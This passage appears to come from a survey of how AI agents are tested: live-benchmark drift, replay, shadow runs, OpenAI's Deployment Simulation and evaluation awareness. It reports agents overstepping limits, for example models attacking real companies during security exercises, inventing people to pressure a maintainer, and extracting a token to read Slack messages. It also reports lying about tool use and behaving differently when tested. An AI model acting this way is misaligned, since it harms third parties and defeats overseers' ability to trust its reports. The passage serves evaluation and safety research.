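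Each version also appeared in two altered forms. One changed the layout and the page code that agents use to find controls. The other added pop-ups that blocked the agent's actions, a disturbance closer to the faults in *WAREX* than to a redesign. Averaged over three models, a skill-learning method called ASI had these success rates:

| Condition | Original version | Changed version |
|---|---|---|
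| No further change | 53.65% | 41.84% |
| Altered layout and page code | 48.80% | 33.19% |
| Blocking pop-ups | 24.43% | 15.79% |

Moving to a new version of the whole system lowered agent scores by about 12 points, while adding pop-ups to the original version lowered them by 29.

The paper attributes the losses to problems with reusing skills, but the ASI agents made only about 10 skill calls per 100 tasks on the changed version, and only one or two of those calls failed while running. Those failures can't explain a loss of 12 tasks in every 100. Some agents may have done worse because they didn't call a skill that would have helped, but much of the decline probably reflects a more general difficulty with unfamiliar pages. Running the same models without skills in all six conditions would separate the two explanations.

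*WebPageBench* makes smaller changes. Its six imitation sites include hotel search and rail booking, and its 152 tasks consist of 65 originals and 87 variants. Of the variants, 82 change exactly one thing in the interface, usually a control. For example, the agent may have to pick a date from a pop-up calendar in one task and type it into a field in the other. Both controls send the same record to the event log, so the tester can use the same check. The tester can subtract an agent's success rate on the variants from its rate on their originals to estimate how much the control matters.

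This design could show that an agent fails because of a particular date picker. Neither a redesign of the whole site nor an ordinary live test can isolate that cause. But the published results combine originals and variants into one score, so they don't yet show how sensitive any agent is to a particular interface control. Separate scores would also be imprecise, because the 87 variants derive from only 25 original tasks and each published result comes from a single run.

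### What each remedy gives up

Testers who stay on live sites can reduce the effect of drift, most simply by adjusting the dates in their tasks. *WebPageBench* moves all of a task's dates forward by the same number of days, so a five-night stay remains five nights long. Emergence WebVoyager sets dates relative to the test day. Both methods keep tasks possible but can't keep them equally hard, since a restaurant table 20 days ahead is easier to find in February than just before Christmas.

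Another approach is to ask only about a fixed period. *WebChoreArena* describes how GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, restricts a question's sources to a period such as January to May 2018. The answer then stays the same for longer, but the benchmark can't test whether an agent finds current information, which is often what people use agents for.

Replacing expired tasks keeps a benchmark at its full size. Xue and colleagues promise to replace theirs with tasks of similar difficulty, which they measure by the number of steps a person needs. Pan and colleagues automate part of the work by replaying recorded actions and flagging those that no longer succeed. They estimate that repairing a task takes about half as much human effort as first annotating it. But two tasks with the same number of steps can differ in difficulty for an agent, so scores before and after the replacement aren't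 strictly comparable. Running one unchanged agent on the old and new tasks on the same day would show whether the new ones are easier.

Akkil and colleagues would instead remove an impossible task and recalculate all earlier scores without it. This keeps old and new results comparable if developers have published a result for every task, but it shrinks the benchmark. If 12% of tasks expired every year, a set of 300 would have about 158 left after five years.

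Under either method, developers need to record which version of the benchmark they used. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) sets out a policy for KNOWS, a benchmark of research tasks. The benchmark's creators promise to check 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand at regular intervals, publish every change as a new version and archive the old ones. The archive lets later readers see what an old score measured, but it can't restore the websites, so a later team still may not be able to reproduce the score.

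A frozen corpus, such as the fixed document collection in BrowseComp-Plus, preserves its documents, so a correct answer stays correct. But the search results never change, and an agent can't fill in a form because no server responds. The documents or answers may also enter the training data of later models, which would then score higher without searching any better.

To compare two agents, a tester can run both on the unmodified live sites. Both attempt each task at the same hour and from the same country, so they face nearly the same prices, layout and defences. *RMSWeb* uses a looser form of this method, testing all its models within the same period because absolute scores can drift.

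Suppose two agents attempt the same 300 tasks side by side. The first alone succeeds on 45 tasks and the second alone on 27, while on the other 228 both succeed or both fail. The first agent leads by 18 tasks, or 6 points. The standard error of this difference is

√(45 + 27 − 18²/300)/300 ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5 to 11.5 points. If each agent had instead attempted its own random sample of 300 tasks, with success rates near 60%, the standard error would have been about 4 points. Expired tasks do little harm here because both agents fail them. They make the lead look smaller but can't reverse it.

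Side-by-side runs can still be unfair if one agent affects the other. The first may book the last table, or two agents on the same connection may trigger defences that one alone would not. Testers can give the agents separate connections of the same kind and randomise which goes first. They should also decide in advance when to repeat a run. *Fara-7B* (2025), a report on a small model that operates a browser, describes repeating runs after connection errors but never because a completed run gave the wrong result. It also reports running each test several times because results on live sites vary so much.

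The main drawback of this method is that testers can't compare a new agent against a score from last year. They have to run the older agent again alongside each new one, which becomes impossible once the developer withdraws the older agent's model.

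## Testing on production traffic: replay, shadow runs and staged release

Even in a well-maintained live benchmark, researchers choose the tasks. A developer whose agent is already in service can instead test a new version on real customer requests. The four common methods for doing this differ mainly in how much of the new version's behaviour reaches customers.

### Four ways to use real requests

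In *replay*, a new model produces the next step of a recorded interaction. No customer is waiting, so the developer can repeat the test with several models. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) extends replay to whole runs with a method it calls mock replay, meant for agents that investigate faults in computer systems. The new model works through an old investigation and receives the same tool results as the old model. The developer can then measure how often the two models reach the same verdict across a batch of 50 investigations, without any calls to live systems.

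In a *shadow run*, the new agent receives a copy of each live request while the current agent serves the customer. The developer records the new agent's output but never shows it to anyone. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) places this stage after tests on fixed prompts, because live traffic has request lengths and server loads that those tests lack. In the restaurant example, both agents receive the request for a table for four on Friday, but only the current agent can book it.

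In a *staged release*, developers give the new agent to a small group of real users and add more if nothing goes wrong. Engineers call the first small share a canary. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) gives the example of a canary that handles ten percent of traffic and automatically returns to the old version if its results get worse. Developers can also start with selected groups. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on the model before its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes restricted use inside the company at first. OpenAI then gave Astra to a limited number of organisations and planned to extend it to all paying users within days.

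A *randomised comparison* randomly assigns users to the old or the new agent over the same period and compares the results. It measures the difference between the versions, whereas a staged release limits the damage a bad version can do. Early-access partners may be more skilled than ordinary customers, so their success rate may not represent everyone's. A canary can serve both purposes if the developer picks its users at random and scores both versions the same way.

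| Method | Whose requests | Effect of the new agent's actions | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past customers | None, unless the tester connects live tools | Forecasting behaviour before release |
| Shadow run | Current customers | None, if the developer blocks all changes | Checking speed, load and early steps |
| Staged release | A small group of current customers | Real bookings | Finding problems before they spread |
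| Randomised comparison | Current customers, assigned by chance | Real bookings | Measuring the difference between versions |

### Where the recording runs out

Replay and shadow runs work well for a chatbot that answers a question with a single message, because the developer gets the complete answer. An agent's run has many steps, and each depends on the result of the one before. Suppose the old agent searched for a restaurant table at seven, found none and asked the customer whether half past seven would do. The customer said yes. In a replay from the start, the new agent might search the restaurant's other branch. The recording contains no result for that search, and the customer's "yes" answers a question the new agent never asked.

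Even rare departures add up over a long run. If the new agent has a 99% chance of matching the recorded action at each step, its chance of still being on the recorded path after 200 steps is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

A developer can stop the replay when the agent first departs from the recording, but then learns only what the agent would have tried next. Mock replay continues with the recorded results, which tests how the new model interprets the same evidence but not which evidence it would look for. If the developer connects the agent to live systems, the results will reflect changes since the recording, and the untested agent could make real bookings. The remaining option is to simulate the missing results.

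A shadow run avoids old data because the new agent can search up-to-date table availability. But the current agent is acting on the same request, and if it books the last table, the new agent finds nothing free and appears to fail. The developer also has to block every step that would change something, so the new agent never sees the consequences of its actions. The customer can't answer the new agent's questions either, because they don't know it exists.

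Recorded requests also reflect what the old agent could do. If the old booking agent couldn't handle parties of more than ten, customers may have stopped asking, and the log would contain few such requests to test a better agent on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that replaying a coding agent's work queue leaves out work that the system rejected before it entered the queue, and that a change of model can alter the tasks people submit. It recommends recording why each item entered the queue, and requires evidence from shadow runs and canaries before a new scheduling policy gets more control over live work.

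### The five steps of Deployment Simulation

In June 2026 OpenAI published Deployment Simulation, which uses replay to estimate how often a new model will misbehave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
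2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close to production as possible.
3. Search the responses automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each known kind, have a judge with fixed instructions count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations and compare the rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with four reasoning models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models. The study excluded business accounts, coding agents, API traffic and conversations with attached files, so the main results describe ordinary chat better than long agent runs.

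The judge, GPT-5 Thinking, checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine mostly involved dishonest or unhelpful conduct, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

### What the forecasts got right and wrong

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will become more common. Among the harmful-content categories, a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing test, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven (54%).

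Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts, the existing test, were ties. It predicted no change because none of the models gave an unsafe response to its extremism prompts. In the other ten cases, Deployment Simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, Deployment Simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, so neither did much better than chance. Across all 20 categories, Deployment Simulation predicted 84% of the large changes correctly.

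Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error factor of 1.5, for example a forecast of 15 cases per 100,000 responses when the true number is 10. Over 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

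This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the actual rates range from about 2 to 322 per 100,000. The published figures for that model give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecast and actual rates, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87.

The researchers had registered a test of exactly this comparison before they looked at the results. It scored each forecast by

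L = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of times the behaviour occurred in N responses. A lower L means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Deployment Simulation did better than the assumption of unchanged rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

A few common behaviours largely determined that average. Without the fabricated-facts category, Deployment Simulation would have had the better average, although dropping a category after seeing the results would not be a fair test. Williams and colleagues point out that Deployment Simulation did better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But selecting those categories favours it, because the assumption of no change is wrong by at least that factor in each. A developer also can't know before release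 which categories will change that much.

The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
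| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method correctly forecast that lying about tools would triple. Its worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast of 17 cases per million responses suggested that this had almost disappeared, but it became three times as common, at 352 per million. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

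The method estimated harmful-content rates better than Challenging Prompts, with lower error in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the forecasts registered before the release of GPT-5.4 showed no significant advantage (p = 0.13). After the release, the team improved the simulation, registered new forecasts before looking at the outcomes, and later corrected a mistake that had made Challenging Prompts look worse. They therefore don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

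Calculator hacking is also the only evidence that the automated search can find new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that searching simulated responses would have revealed it before release. However, the behaviour was fairly common, and they already knew about it when they ran the search.

A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team calculates that any new kind occurring in more than about 0.003% of conversations would almost certainly have appeared at least ten times. This rules out such behaviour only if the search always catches something that occurs ten times, which the team assumed. The method can't reliably detect rarer failures. Something that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

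### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people have different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, after its release, on its own conversations. They write r(X → Y) for the rate at which model X misbehaves when it continues conversations recorded with model Y, and r(X) for its actual rate in use. The error of the forecast is then the product of two ratios:

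r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)]

The first ratio on the right compares GPT-5.4 in the simulation with GPT-5.4 in use, on the same kind of conversations, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The second keeps the model and the simulation the same and changes only the source of the conversations. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the two effects cancel out and the forecast will be right by accident.

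The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was software, since fixed, that generated responses differently from the production system.

Using the conversations may not reduce forecast error for other releases. GPT-5.4 replaced a similar chatbot, and people probably used both in similar ways. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that use will stay similar when a model gains major new abilities or tools. They also found that the typical variation within one model's period of use was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although updates to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations might therefore improve the forecasts.

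### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one run, and many depend on files or services that have changed since. Rebuilding everything exactly is often impossible, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the very harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a second language model write the tools' responses instead. They tested this on about 120,000 runs in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had four aids:

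- The record of the original run, so that the same command could get the same result, including temporary failures.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands.
- A searchable database of tool calls and responses from other runs.
- Read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, GPT-5.4 saw the shared start of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. Without the aids, it chose the simulated ending in 11.6% of cases. With all four aids, it did so in 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid tested also helped on its own.

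Running commands on real code is probably very important. In EnvSimBench, models that had to predict changes to stored data from the code alone were usually wrong. The record of the original run is less useful when the new model takes a very different path, which is when simulation is most needed.

The 49.5% figure also applies only to that discriminator. In the later tests for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a newer discriminator chose the simulated ending in about 42% of cases, so it could sometimes tell the difference. Comparing misbehaviour rates in the two settings is a more direct check. When GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in real use.

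### Whether models recognise a replay

A model that recognises a test may behave differently, so Williams and colleagues compared how test-like each kind of material seemed to GPT-5.2. One copy of the model produced the responses, and a separate copy classified the complete records as real use or evaluation. Other monitors checked the model's reasoning for explicit statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about graders or oversight.

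| Material | Classified as an evaluation | Stated that it was a test | Thought about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Traditional tests | 99–100% | 0–27% | 0.8–76% |

The 5.4% consists of false alarms, many from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. A similar rate for replayed conversations is unsurprising, because everything before the last response comes from a real user.

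The traditional tests in this comparison included exam questions, coding benchmarks and scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, but not Challenging Prompts. The classifier relied mainly on obvious signs, such as a request to produce a file called solution.py. OpenAI says that many of its own tests use production traffic and don't have this problem. The near-100% rates therefore apply to artificial tests, not to every test that developers used before Deployment Simulation.

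### Later forecasts at OpenAI

OpenAI had already used an early form of the method on coding agents for GPT-5.5. The company estimated that the new model would misbehave slightly more often than GPT-5.4, mostly in minor ways, such as making changes when the user had only asked a question. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations made some honest responses look like fabrications.

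OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) compares the old and new models on ChatGPT conversations and on coding work. In the coding test, both models continued the same recorded runs. Any distortion that affects both models by the same factor cancels out in the comparison. For coding work inside the company, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take severe actions that users hadn't asked for, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Monitoring of actual internal use found an increase of similar size.

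This is encouraging evidence that the method can work for agents. But some of the recorded runs came from an almost finished version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave the simulation an advantage that a forecast made only from an older model's runs wouldn't have. OpenAI also couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol continue 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's, a 53% reduction. With so few cases, the true reduction could be from about 30% to 70%. In one flagged run, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission.

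Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The reduction in severe flags was still about 57% among tasks where neither model showed such awareness. OpenAI considers the discriminator's 42.6% a better measure of whether the simulation seems real, because several models produced the original traffic. But that mix of models doesn't explain why Astra showed awareness more than three times as often as Sol on the same tasks. The close match for GPT-5.2 in ordinary chats therefore may not hold for newer models with simulated tools.

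### What real users add

A staged release can catch problems that a simulation has missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in calculator hacking from 11.0 to 35.2 cases per 100,000, at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need a randomised comparison with about 62,000 responses from each model, or somewhat more if the same users contribute many of them. That is a small number for a popular chatbot, but a specialised booking agent could take months to produce that many.

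*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* argues that developers need both kinds of test because they fail in different ways. A change can do well on a curated set of documents but badly on the unusual ones that customers send. The paper's remedy, automatically returning to the old version, works less well for agents because it doesn't undo actions the new version has already taken. A customer may also not discover a wrong booking until they arrive at the restaurant, so the developer should keep the canary small until the dates of enough bookings have passed.

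Random assignment can also give the wrong answer when agents compete with each other. Suppose 200 customers want 100 restaurant tables, and half of the customers have the new agent. If it is faster, its users might get 60 tables and the others 40, an apparent advantage of 20 percentage points. But if everyone then receives the new agent, 200 customers still compete for 100 tables, so 50% succeed, the same as when everyone had the old one. Developers can reduce this problem by assigning each city to a single version, since customers in different cities rarely want the same table.

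### A public substitute for outside testers

Only the developer has access to its production traffic. To find out whether outsiders could use replay too, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering people free access to older OpenAI models if they agreed to have their chats published.

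Three GPT-5-series models continued 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on the results differed from actual ChatGPT rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The judge used the models' private reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outside testers usually can't read it. When the judge didn't have access to this reasoning, the average error for dishonesty rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant.

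Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, but the range covering 95% of them includes errors of up to a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, as for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and few resembled a long task with tools, so WildChat is a poor substitute for the traffic of a booking or coding agent.

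Public conversations allow comparisons between companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring common faults, such as invented facts, more than rare and dangerous behaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge, OpenAI's o3, produced almost the same ranking but could share that bias.

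## When an agent misjudges whether its setting is real

GPT-5.2 seldom took replayed conversations for tests, but testers invent much more of a replica or staged scenario, so an agent is more likely to recognise those as tests. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and so look safer than it is. An agent can also mistake a real setting for a test and behave worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

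In the first case, the agent is right about its setting, but the tester is wrong to trust the result. In the second, the agent is wrong about its setting, and the people it deals with bear the consequences.

### Two suspicions with opposite effects

An agent can suspect that the services and people around it are fake, or that someone is checking whether it behaves as its developer intends. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) call the first suspicion *simulation awareness* and measure it separately from the second. Their study comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests advanced models.

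| What the agent concludes | If it is in a test | If it is in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing here is real | It may take liberties, so the test overstates the harm it would do | It may harm real people |
| Someone is checking my conduct | It may behave better, so the test understates the harm | It probably behaves well, for a mistaken reason |

A booking agent that thinks the restaurant is fake might reserve six tables to be sure of getting one. The same agent might reserve only one table if it thinks the tester is looking for wasteful bookings. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a score is too high or too low just from learning that the agent knew it was being tested.

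### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers measure a model's awareness of being tested in different ways, such as asking it what its task is for or searching its reasoning for unprompted remarks, and the results can differ widely. When Järviniemi and colleagues ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 through 100 simulated security exercises, it raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of runs. When they asked it afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers.

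The 2% may be too low, because a model can suspect something without writing it down. The 45% may overstate what the model was thinking during the task, because the question prompts it to think about the matter. Wording also affects the answers. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often got a different response from a direct question about the internet.

Neither figure shows whether awareness changed what the model did. To test this, a tester has to change only the evidence about the setting and count the agent's actions, much as ABxLab did with product labels. Two groups have done this after agents attacked real targets during security tests.

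### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside company, in which an agent has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. None of the instructions listed which systems the agent was allowed to attack.

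| Model | What it did | What it said about its setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software in a public repository, then used a login leaked by one of the 15 machines that installed it | The internet it had reached was a simulation |
| An internal research model | Broke into a third party's system after its own target had shut down | The internet was a complete replica, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
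| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded and altered user records at a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company was real but belonged to the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took over an outsider's machine and read one person's data | The machines belonged to the exercise |

Only the first two models mistook the real world for a simulation. Opus 4.7 knew its target was real but misjudged whether it had permission, so a more realistic setting would not have helped. The Opus 4.6 version never called its surroundings simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning steps it took the machines it attacked to be part of the exercise.

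Such cases were rare. The four incidents involved seven runs, because four runs of Opus 4.7 attacked the same company. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of runs, then about 481 million, and found no other incidents as serious. But probably few of those runs combined an open internet connection, a target that the agent couldn't reach or break into, and instructions saying it had no internet access. The low count is therefore weak evidence of what models would do under those conditions.

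### What changed when researchers edited the evidence

Anthropic took the models back to points shortly before their harmful actions, changed what they had just seen, and let them continue. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the researchers added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details. The share of continuations in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of continuations, the same as without the added signs.

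Stronger statements did have an effect. When a line of output explicitly identified the host as live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued with its original approach, though in 22% of cases it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder that only the named systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40% of the time when three of its own turns had followed the reminder.

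Opus 4.7 responded to statements that access was prohibited, but not to further evidence that the company was real. It acted against the real company in about 69% of unedited continuations. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old left the rate at 67%, as expected if the model had already identified the company as real. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining cases were harmless reading of public pages. A note from the operator prohibiting access cut it to zero.

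The internal research model eventually recognised that the company was real and withdrew, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model withdrew within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations. It always withdrew when the researchers wrote into its reasoning that the company was real, and never did when they wrote that the internet was simulated. Its belief about the setting therefore affected its behaviour much more than Mythos 5's did, but it rarely reached the correct belief without help.

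### Was the mistake an honest one?

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed the first three incidents. At the time, the company thought they were closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 and the internal model were biased towards that belief, and that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

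The main evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic showed each output from the incident to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the other 27%.

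This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The fresh copies had to answer a question that the original model was free to ignore and, unlike the original, they hadn't been told that there was no internet access. An agent that has been told this by its operator has good reason to doubt a web page that looks real. But the false instruction can't explain why Mythos 5 treated signs of reality as further proof of a simulation, for example when it assumed that the security companies inspecting its software were scripted actors, or why it proceeded after saying that the target might be real.

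Other results support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible real harm in 27% of answers when Anthropic described the question as private, compared with 13% otherwise. When it had conceded some risk and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions 7% of the time. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real, then lowered the estimate to 2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. Anthropic also found hints of unspoken doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers them inconclusive.

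A mistaken belief stated in an agent's reasoning can also mislead the person or monitor judging the run. An automatic monitor that Anthropic used to look for reckless behaviour flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it did not. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation had made the actions seem permissible.

### Anthropic's replication

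To measure how common the behaviour was, Anthropic built a simulated version of the exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. These actions included faking an identity, deceiving a person and breaking into a system.

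The newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but not better than every model before it. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had rates of 21% and 22%. Anthropic says Mythos 5 did worst in every replication, although in one scenario Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic cautions that the replication is itself a simulation. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model's output had correctly described something about the situation as fake. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the output treated the computers as real but the people as bots. The language model that simulated the surroundings may have made the simulation apparent, because the messages it wrote for the simulated people could read like a language model's. It also actively probed for bad behaviour, which a fixed environment would not do. The 31% could therefore reflect a reasonable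 inference about an unconvincing test, a readiness to do harm whenever a task is impossible, or both.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to records and staff for an initial eight weeks. It does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. METR's October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), is separate from this investigation. It was based only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

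### The UK test with deliberate internet access

UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a comparison of two practice networks in which seven models made 122 runs in July. The institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and turned off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped the runs within about an hour.

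In 10 of the 122 runs, agents went outside the scope of the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

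Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports misconduct in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), compared with one run in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind. On a replica, the tester would have erased those traces before the next run, but on the real internet they remained and made misconduct easier for later agents.

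The test design also encouraged the behaviour. In some runs, a faulty instruction led the agent to think it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope, and it had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. UK AISI had not expected anything so severe. It notes that some agents went out of scope even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

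### Replaying the UK incident

In August UK AISI couldn't say how far Mythos 5 had believed it was in a fictional scenario. The model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas". Järviniemi and colleagues investigated by editing a summary of the model's earlier work. The harness periodically has the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary, because long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in. The original summary contained words such as "persona" and "sim", which carried the mistake into the next stretch of work.

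The researchers replaced those words with neutral ones and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Starting from each version, they asked the model about its situation and also let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another language model simulated its tools' responses, and there was no connection to the internet.

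After about four edits, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but its conduct didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack or prepared to in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued or prepared to in three of 25. The true rate with that instruction could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but the instruction clearly changed the model's conduct, whereas the facts about the maintainer did not.

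This agrees with Anthropic's experiments, where hints that the setting was real changed what Mythos 5 said more than what it did. In an apparent conflict, a plain statement that the target was live stopped the model in Anthropic's tests but not in UK AISI's. The statement's position may explain the difference, since Anthropic put it in the latest output and UK AISI put it in a summary of past work. Position may matter because Anthropic's reminders about scope became much less effective after a few turns.

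Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between what they said and what they did. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files in their projects. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 such arguments, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training rewarded it, but they had no access to the training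 data.

### A lower rate with two explanations

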